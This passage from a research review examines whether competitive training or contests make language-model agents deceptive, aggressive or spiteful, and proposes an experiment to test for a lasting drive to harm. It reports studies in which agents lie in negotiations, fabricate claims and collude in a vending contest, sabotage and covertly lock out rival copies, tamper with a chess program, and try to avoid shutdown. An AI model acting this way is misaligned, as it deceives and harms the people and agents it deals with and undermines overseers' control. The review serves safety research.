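The harm in this study falls mainly on the audience. A rival seller loses a sale, as in any contest, but the customer may buy a watch case advertised as silicone even though the product information never mentions silicone. The models came closest to attacking rivals in the campaign statements, where trained models sometimes accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution. A measure of harm to co-players alone, like the tagging counts in Gathering, would miss most of the harm in this study.

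### Negotiation and hidden-role games

In a negotiation, an agent can profit by deceiving the other party. In *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargained over goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and in some versions only one side knew both limits. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to increase their own profit got better deals but also became less honest.

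The models already tended to mislead before training, and training strengthened that tendency. The researchers scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone. When only one side knew both limits, untrained models on that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

When the buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive. The seller got the better deal, and their combined gain fell below that of untrained agents. In this game the price only decides how the two sides split the gain from a sale, so the combined gain can fall only if more negotiations end without a deal. Untrained models had reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time.

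Hard bargaining can also work on new opponents. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that progressed from naive offers to sophisticated persuasion. It captured more than twice the share of the available gain that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4, and did well against stronger opponents it had not faced in training. Persuasion does not require lying, so this result alone does not show that the model became less honest.

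A study of hidden-role games gives more detail about what carries over from training. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three of these games, including Werewolves. In each game, the majority tries to identify the hidden players, who win by avoiding detection. The researchers first trained the model to imitate winning play by stronger models, then used GRPO to reward it for winning. The table gives its win rates in these three games and in three it had not trained on.

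| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model got better at both finding hidden players and hiding, but only the first improvement carried over to an opponent it had never played against. It may have learned what one opponent failed to notice rather than a general skill at deception. Trained agents also shared information more openly and coordinated their votes with teammates, so a reward for winning a team game can teach cooperation as well as deception.

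The model improved less reliably in new games. Its win rate against the training opponent in the three unfamiliar games rose from 39.7% to 54.4%. When He and colleagues repeated the training, the win rate reached 51.4% and then fell to 38.1%. In a wider set of 17 games, the improvement came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, bargaining games. Results in bluffing games did not change significantly.

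*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewards for winning or losing alone do not reliably teach these games. Starting from imitation may have helped He and colleagues' models. Adding rewards for specific behaviour made models better at steering votes and group decisions, but the designers chose that behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of what competition alone teaches.

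He and colleagues also included a test outside games, called AI-LieDar, where an assistant has an incentive to conceal negative information. This kind of test can detect dishonesty towards users, but not a learned tendency to harm rivals.

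## Language-model agents in scarce or competitive settings without such training

The language models in the previous section became greedy or less honest through training on the games they played. Other researchers put models into contests without such training. The model reads the rules in a prompt and chooses its actions while its weights stay fixed. If it attacks, the cause is its earlier training, the prompt or the situation, because it has not learned to attack from rewards in the game.

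### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in a world like Sugarscape, but without its fixed combat rule. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still or send a message, and 150 to produce offspring. Each food source provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give energy to a neighbour or attack one to take its energy.

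The prompt sets no goal, but it states that agents can "attack and kill" others to get their energy. The models therefore did not have to discover attacking or its benefit, unlike the small networks in Gathering. Other wordings, such as "attack and eliminate", gave similar results.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other at the start would at most double that. The table shows the share of trials in which each model attacked or shared energy. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

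| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed an order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
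| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

The paper does not give the number of trials, but it seems to be six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the published averages also fit. For example, GPT-4.1-mini shared energy 2.83 times on average in the game version, with a standard deviation of 6.94, which is what six trials give if one had 17 shares and the others had none. GPT-4o's 83.3% therefore seems to mean five attacks in six trials. With so few trials, seeing no attacks is also weak evidence that a model rarely attacks. A model that attacked a third of the time would show no attacks in six trials about 9% of the time.

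The game version added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. With this sentence, GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression without the sentence may have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But if the sentence had no effect, chance would still split six attacks this unevenly between the two versions about 8% of the time. Even if the effect is real, GPT-4o may have continued the kind of story each prompt suggested, which was a fight for life without the sentence and a friendly game with it.

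The poison test is also evidence against a single survival instinct. Agents had to fetch treasure and were told that the only route to it led through poison that would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half of its trials, yet always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it never attacked and often gave its energy away. Refusing may not even show a wish to survive, since an agent that expects to die on the way would also expect to fail to deliver the treasure.

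The attacks were probably instrumental. One agent apologised to its target and said it needed energy to survive. Another wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it, so some attacks may have been retaliation. The effect of scarcity is unclear because there was no matching two-agent trial with food. In a longer simulation with food, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sometimes attacked.

### Scarcity in other simulated worlds

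Claude models do attack in some settings. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a nine-by-nine grid where 24 units of food grew back each turn. The experiments varied how much food each agent needed to stay alive. Attacking used up one of the attacker's tokens, and its only listed effect was damage to the target, so the likely benefit was less competition for food.

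| Food needed per agent per turn | Agents the food could support | Attacks | Turns played | Attacks per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 | 1.27 and 1.42 |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 60 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | 60 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 4 | 39 | 58 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |

The number of attacks fell as food became scarcer, the opposite of what happened in Gathering. But agents in the harsher runs died sooner, so they had fewer chances to attack. Attacks made up 9.5% of actions (19 of 201) in the harshest run, compared with about 12% or 13% in the mildest. This difference is too small to interpret from one or two runs per setting. Food was also short in every run, so the experiment does not show what these agents would do when food was plentiful.

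In another run, agents needed little food and could reproduce and send messages. They never attacked. Pasichnyk attributes this to competition for mates, but the result comes from a single run on a smaller grid with several new rules, so any of these changes could be responsible.

Information can matter as well as scarcity. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), language models build up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military units than its target. Each side loses as many units as the target had, and the attacker seizes up to one unit of industry for each military unit it has left. For example, an attacker with five military units facing a target with two would have three left and could seize up to three units of industry.

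Agents attacked more when they could see their neighbours' status, probably because it let them pick targets they could beat. Yet more of the natural resource survived, as in the commons game, and more agents coexisted. Agents also misled each other about their plans even when the prompt had not said they could lie. Allowing lies mainly increased bluffing and attempts to divert attention, rather than attacks on neighbours they had promised to spare.

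Agents facing scarcity can harm humans as well as rivals. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes four agents that share a battery and can also tap a forbidden power grid, at the expense of humans. When the battery was small and ran out after one round, three of the four headed for the grid. In another scenario, an agent did the same on the first turn to gain an early advantage, even though it described its power as relatively high.

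### Emails between competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a longer contest built by Andon Labs, language-model agents (usually four) run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices, buys stock from suppliers and can email or trade with its rivals. Each agent is scored on its own profit.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents in 20 of these simulations, covering 13 models. They used a language model to classify the emails and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They labelled 325 emails, or 12.6%, as misaligned, and every simulation had some. This category covers very different kinds of harm:

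- False claims made up 211 of the 325 emails. Most false claims were about past payments or deliveries.
- Collusion, such as fixing prices, accounted for about 21%, or some 68 emails. It helps the rivals who take part and harms customers.
- Manipulation and threats made up the remaining 46 or so. Threats are the closest thing here to an attack on a rival. The paper gives no separate total for them, but even with manipulation they come to less than 2% of all emails.

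The false claims may often have been mistakes. Li and colleagues found no stated intention to deceive in the 131 cases where they could read a summary of the sender's reasoning, though a summary can omit such intentions. All the false claims about payments concerned facts that the agent could have checked in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had read those records within the previous simulated day.

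Agents with low stock were more likely to send misaligned emails. Their odds of doing so were 1.58 times as high, enough to raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The link was weaker when other language models classified the emails, and it almost disappeared when all three classifiers had to agree. In an exploratory breakdown, the link came from manipulation, for which the odds were 8.61 times as high, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 2.60 to 39.15). Low stock had no clear link to false claims, or to collusion and threats combined. The evidence suggests that agents short of stock put more pressure on their rivals, perhaps to obtain goods, but not that they threatened them more.

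Misaligned emails were most strongly linked to how the other agent had behaved. If at least one of that agent's last five emails was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. Agents sent fewer misaligned emails as the year went on. More capable models were no more likely to send them, or to direct them at weaker rivals.

Li and colleagues found no instructions for or against deception or collusion in the prompts they could search, but a prompt can encourage harm without mentioning either. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's tests, quotes one Arena prompt in which agents are told that only the most profitable will continue after a year and the others face shutdown. Given this goal of outranking other agents, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "substantially more aggressive" than two earlier Claude models.

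Results for successive Claude models show no steady trend. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had fixed prices, steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a considerable markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that, of these tactics, the later model used only price-fixing, and less often. But in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

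TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in a newer round, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. If these were agreements not to undercut each other, breaking one would reduce a rival's sales but could lower prices for customers. A count of broken truces is therefore a poor measure of overall harm.

### Copies of a model with conflicting tasks

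Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence of agents attacking each other. Three copies of a Claude model worked on the same program for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one language could end up in use, so the agents were competing even though nobody had described the task as a contest.

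All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, shut down each other's programs and locked each other out of the system, sometimes disguising what they had done. Nobody had told them to do this, but each instruction could be carried out only if the other two were not.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. Some agents running Mythos, one of the most capable models, first locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated.

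In many of the truces, agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than being hostile. They then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. This behaviour fits instrumental harm much better than spite, since an agent that wanted to hurt the others would have no reason to stop once it understood their instructions. Researchers could test this further by giving all three agents the same target language after the fighting has started and checking whether any sabotage continues.

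### Trait changes after competitive play

Competition can also change how a model describes itself. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a yes-or-no questionnaire before and after games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. For five rounds, three players chatted and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The prompt described each of them as "a competitive game player", and the player with the highest total score won.

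The questionnaire covered 12 traits, each scored by the share of answers that matched it. Four were antisocial: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, willingness to manipulate people, and the belief that the end justifies the means. The table shows the average change across these four traits, in percentage points, and the change in agreeableness. In the mixed games, one opponent had instructions to be kind and the other had instructions to win by any means, including lying.

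| Model | Antisocial traits, ordinary opponents | Antisocial traits, mixed opponents | Agreeableness, ordinary opponents | Agreeableness, mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | −9 | −15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | −17 | −32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +4 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two models gave more antisocial answers after competitive play, especially when one opponent was malicious. Qwen gave fewer, and gpt-oss's answers barely changed.

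These changes happen within a conversation, and the model's weights stay the same. When the model answers the second questionnaire, its context contains the record of the game, including any betrayals. Chang and colleagues used fresh agents for every game, and in a new conversation without that record, the model would start from its original answers. The training described in the previous section changes the weights, so its effects can carry over to later conversations.

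The questionnaire also records what a model agrees with, which may differ from what it would do. Chang and colleagues did not compare the games with a friendly conversation of the same length, so some of the change may come from the length of the games rather than from competition.

Repeating the original instructions during the game usually made the model's answers more antisocial, perhaps because those instructions told it that it was a competitive player. Adding statements that matched the answers it had given before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, worked much better. DeepSeek's psychopathy score fell by 8 points with these statements but rose by 30 when the researchers only repeated the instructions. However, the statements came from the same collection as the questionnaire, so the model had in effect seen some of the answers. Measuring how often it betrays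 a new opponent would be a better test of the method.

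## Whether competitive training leaves a general drive to harm

Since the effects of competitive training can outlast the game, it matters what the training taught. A learned attack could be:

- A tactic. The agent harms others only where this brings it more reward.
- A habit. The agent attacks in situations that resemble those where attacking used to pay, whether or not it still does.
- A preference for others' loss. The agent will give up reward to harm others, which is spite.

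All three can look the same in the training game, but they differ in a new game where the agent must give something up to do harm and gains nothing from it. Suppose the agent has plenty of apples, a stranger picks apples in a separate room, and the agent can give up some of its own apples to destroy some of the stranger's.

| | Tactic | Habit | Preference for others' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offers | Declines | Harms if the setting resembles training | Harms |
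| Higher price | Still declines | Changes little | Harms less, and stops above some price |
| Unfamiliar way of doing harm | Ignores it | Ignores it | Uses it |
| Further training where harm costs reward | Has nothing to unlearn | Stops in the situations that come up | Stops in those situations, but may do harm in others |

An agent may need a few tries to find out that harm is useless, so one early attack does not rule out a tactic.

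Some earlier cases fit the first two columns. The copies of Claude that stopped their sabotage once they understood each other's instructions seem to have used it as a tactic. The background agents in Territory: Rooms, which had trained among extreme aggressors, may have fought out of habit. There is less evidence about preferences, because few of the experiments put agents in situations where harming others worsened their own results and gained them nothing.

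### The case for concern

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite. In the first, spite works as a commitment device that makes others give way, as in the fishery.

Harming others is a direct proxy for reward in some training schemes, such as those that keep whichever agent scores highest. Zero-sum games have a similar problem. In every position, the moves that best raise an agent's own score are also the moves that best lower its opponent's, so the results of play cannot favour one goal over the other.

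The third route is imitation. People often retaliate when they gain nothing from it, including in economic games where they know they won't meet the other player again. A model that learns from human demonstrations or ratings could pick up this preference for retaliation, even if it never trains on a contest.

The last route is faulty generalization, where a preference that worked well in the training games leads to bad behavior elsewhere. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that cooperate until a partner defects once and then defect forever. If every agent does this, nobody defects and the punishment never happens, so training doesn't reward agents for softening it. Outside training, these agents could retaliate endlessly against a stranger who makes a single mistake.

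They focus on preferences because they expect these to outlast other parts of an agent's policy, since agents will generally act to preserve what they want. But they are not confident that developers could prevent spite in a model whose training has otherwise gone wrong. That depends largely on how much a model's final goals are shaped by what it learned earlier in training, which is called path dependence.

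If path dependence is high, an early tendency to harm others in certain circumstances might become a lasting goal. Developers could try to prevent the tendency, but they would need to predict which tendencies a training scheme produces and what goals they turn into. If path dependence is low, the result depends on the training objective and on which solutions neural networks learn most easily. A less competitive objective could then help, unless networks tend to develop goals of their own and only act as the objective requires during training.

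*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly argues that competitive training could select for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards out-groups in AI systems, as evolution plausibly did in humans. The danger is greatest when developers select systems on relative performance, or when the systems' objectives directly conflict. Such a disposition could affect how an agent pursues almost any goal.

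This argument rests mainly on evolutionary theory and an analogy with humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes only one experiment alongside it, in which Vallinder and Hughes let successive generations of language-model agents inherit successful strategies in a repeated social dilemma. Claude populations kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation declined from about 70% in GPT-4 populations and was often below 60% in Gemini populations. The same kind of selection affected the models differently, so competition alone does not determine the outcome.

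### The case for a mere tactic

When an agent learns only from its own reward, its objective has no term for other agents' losses. Macé and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to develop preferences about others' interests when those interests are easy to observe, and the agents in Gathering could not see their rival's score.

Further training can also remove harm that no longer pays, as when McKee's selfish agents gave up a fining beam that brought them no advantage. A very simple policy shows how this works. Suppose an agent commits a useless act with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where training adjusts the number θ, and each act costs c. The expected loss is cp. If training moves θ in the direction that reduces this loss, p changes at a rate proportional to

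−c × p² × (1 − p)²

The act becomes less likely whenever it reduces the agent's reward, and the decline is faster when the reduction is larger. But the decline is more than 600 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. Training of this kind would soon make useless harm uncommon but could take a very long time to eliminate it. It also doesn't directly correct behavior in situations that never come up in training, so a leftover preference for harm could survive there.

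Competitive play may also teach skills that involve no hostility, such as the habit of working through a problem case by case, which Liu and colleagues traced from games to mathematics. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on both cooperative and competitive games, and found that they then performed better in general multi-agent systems. This suggests that competitive training need not make a model a bad teammate, although the improvement may have come from the cooperative games.

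The evidence that language models gain general skills from zero-sum play is fairly recent. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found minimal improvement in its strictly competitive setting, where models tended to overfit. In *GameSmith*, Li and colleagues found that the benefits grew with the number of game families. Variety should discourage tricks that work in only one game and favour whatever helps in all of them, including both careful reasoning and wanting the opponent to lose. Adding games where both players can win would make it possible to reward careful reasoning without also rewarding the desire for the opponent to lose.

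Evidence from humans is also somewhat reassuring. Macé and colleagues note that a general preference for seriously harming others is rare in people, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. If competition shaped human preferences, it seems to have produced hostility under particular conditions much more often than a general drive to harm.

### What remains when the reward changes

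To test whether learned behaviour persists, researchers could train agents under one reward, switch to another and see which behaviour remains. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) switched rewards in this way in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, but to find better strategies. They trained agents under several altered rewards, chose the agents that did best in the original game, and then fine-tuned them on the original reward.

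One of their games was a simplified version of Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents hunt scripted cells that flee. They catch more by surrounding their prey together, but the larger agent can eat its partner. Agents trained only on their own reward first learned to hunt, sometimes together. Then one would eat the other by accident and get a large bonus, which made the agents aggressive. They ended up staying apart and hunting alone.

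In the standard version, an agent loses reward when it loses mass, and the best altered reward was one that the two agents shared. In the version that Tang and colleagues call aggressive, losing mass carries no penalty, and the best altered reward gave no bonus for eating the partner. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Version and training | Reward | Prey caught together | Times one agent ate the other |
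|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original reward only | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Standard, shared reward | 3.84 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| Standard, shared reward and then original | 4.34 | 2.03 | 0.55 |
| Aggressive, original reward only | 3.55 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Aggressive, no bonus for eating partner | 5.97 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| Aggressive, no bonus and then original | 8.91 | 2.04 | 0.90 |

In the standard version, cooperation hardly declined after the agents went back to their own rewards, and it stayed about four times as common as under the original reward alone. The last column is a poor measure of hostility because, in the aggressive version, it includes a strategy where agents take turns letting each other eat part of them, which benefits both.

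The agents did not need any lasting concern for each other to keep cooperating. Tang and colleagues' analysis of the Stag Hunt shows why. If a partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns an agent more than defecting when

q × (R − T) > (1 − q) × (P − S)

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −10, q must exceed a threshold of 11/12, or about 92%. If both agents start above this threshold, training on their own rewards makes them cooperate more, and if both start below it, they learn to defect. Agents that start with random tendencies have at most a 16% chance of learning to cooperate. Earlier training under another reward can put them above the threshold, and training on their own rewards then keeps them there.

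Aggression could persist in the same way in any game where the best reply is to fight a co-player that fights and to stay peaceful with one that is peaceful. Aggression that continues after the rewards change is therefore not enough to show spite. Tang and colleagues' experiment also concerns behaviour that still earned reward after the switch. Rewarding agents heavily for eating their partner, then penalising them for it, would test more directly for a drive to harm.

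Tang and colleagues also trained an agent against both cooperative and competitive opponents, then changed its opponent halfway through a game. When a cooperative opponent replaced a competitive one, the agent caught prey with it 1.0 times on average, compared with 1.4 for a specialist cooperator and 0.3 for a specialist competitor. Within a single game, the agent largely dropped behaviour that no longer suited its opponent, as we would expect if that behaviour were a tactic.

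### Whether narrow harmful training spreads

Language models give more reason to worry that harmful behaviour will spread beyond the task it was learned on. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to coding 20% of the time, compared with 0% before this training. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

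The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just what it writes. Both players in a game of noughts and crosses agree to compete, so beating an opponent seems closer to supplying insecure code on request. Convincing a trusting partner that scissors beat rock, as one of Piche's agents did, seems closer to hiding a flaw in code. If the same principle applies to games, training that rewards deceiving a trusting partner is more likely to have broad effects than training on board games.

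Exploiting a scoring rule is even closer to what competitive agents learn. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on 1,073 examples of an assistant giving a poor answer that exploited a stated scoring rule, after removing examples with harmful content. After this training, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94% of chess games by tampering with the program. It also sometimes encouraged violence or tried to avoid being shut down, though it generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code. Training only on the coding examples did not cause this wider misalignment.

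The models in both studies learned by imitating written examples, not by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. The tests also mostly measured the text the models produced, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may not predict harm in practice. The studies show that narrow training can have broad effects, but they don't show that training a model to win games would.

El and Zou did train models to win, and they call the result emergent misalignment, the term Betley and colleagues use. Harmful content increased in nine of El and Zou's ten comparisons. But they measured it on new products, candidates and news stories within the tasks the models had trained on, where a learned tactic would carry over just as well as a broader disposition to harm.

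Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer one explanation for why misbehaviour learned on a narrow task spreads. A model can learn to misbehave only on that task, but general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances. They obtained the narrow version by penalising unwanted changes in the model's output during training. If competitive training works similarly, a tactic learned in games might spread beyond them unless developers add a similar constraint.

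In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task. None clearly produced a better-aligned model that had learned the task equally well. This suggests low path dependence in that case, but the order of training mattered a great deal in Tang's games, so a finding about one kind of training may not apply to another.

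Later training on harmless examples can reduce the misalignment, according to earlier work that Betley and colleagues summarise. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misalignment so that it appears only when certain cues are present. A model might therefore behave well in ordinary conversation but become hostile when a prompt resembles a contest.

### A decisive experiment

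*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two questions as largely unanswered: whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects survive fine-tuning. Language models are convenient for testing this because researchers can explain a new game to them in a prompt, without further training.

Researchers could train three groups of copies of one model. Two groups would play the same kinds of mixed-motive game, one rewarded with its own points and the other with its own points minus the co-player's. The third would train on solo puzzles for the same number of steps, to show what training does without co-players. The group rewarded only for its own points would need more games with scarce resources, so that both game-playing groups harm their co-players equally often during training. Otherwise,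 the group with relative rewards might harm new co-players more just because it had more practice at harming.

Each model would then meet a stranger once. The prompt would state that there is no ranking, that the stranger cannot respond, and that the model should earn as many points as it can. The model could give up some of its own points to remove 5 of the stranger's, give up the same number to give the stranger 5, or do nothing.

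A test for a general drive to harm could be modeled on two existing experiments. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend their own money to destroy five times as much of someone else's bonus, knowing that nobody would gain. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from a partner. But both experiments gave a reason for resentment, because the targets in the first had looked up a language model's answer and the partners in the second had just refused to share. The new test should leave out any provocation, then add it in a separate condition to measure vengefulness.

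Varying the price would help to identify the motive. In reward-mixing terms, an agent gains by paying c to remove h whenever its weight w on the stranger's points is below −c/h. For h = 5, this gives:

| Price | Change in lead | Wants only its own points (w = 0) | Wants a lead (w = −1) | Wants the stranger to lose (w = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | Declines | Harms | Harms |
| 3 | +2 | Declines | Harms | Harms |
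| 5 | 0 | Declines | Indifferent | Harms |
| 7 | −2 | Declines | Declines | Harms |

An agent that gives up 7 points to remove 5 of its opponent's falls further behind, so a drive to be ahead cannot explain its choice. An agent that harms out of habit would probably do so at nearly the same rate however many points it had to give up.

A model's mistakes could look like spite. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counted how often models broke a promise when doing so lowered both their own payoff and the group's. The average rates for nine models ranged from 3% to 14%. In one of the six games, every model did this, at rates between 16% and 53%, while in two others none did. These broken promises seem more likely to come from confusion about particular games than from a general wish to do harm.

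The experiment should therefore include an option that takes the same number of points from the model but leaves the stranger's points alone. How often models choose this option would show how often they waste points by accident. If mistakes occur 5% of the time, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 430 offers per group. Results can also differ between training runs, so each group would need several independently trained models.

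The same offers should appear both in a prompt that resembles the training games and in an ordinary office task. A habit should be strongest in the game-like prompt, since Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when questions resembled the training data. Some offers should also suggest that nobody is monitoring the model, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes for tests of this kind, in case signs of monitoring improve its behavior.

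Finally, researchers could train all the models further, rewarding them only for their own points. They would use some of the offers for this training and hold back others that involve different ways to harm the stranger. If the relative-reward models stop harming the stranger in the training offers but still give up points to do so in the held-back offers, and do so less often when they must give up more points, the best explanation would be a preference for others' loss.
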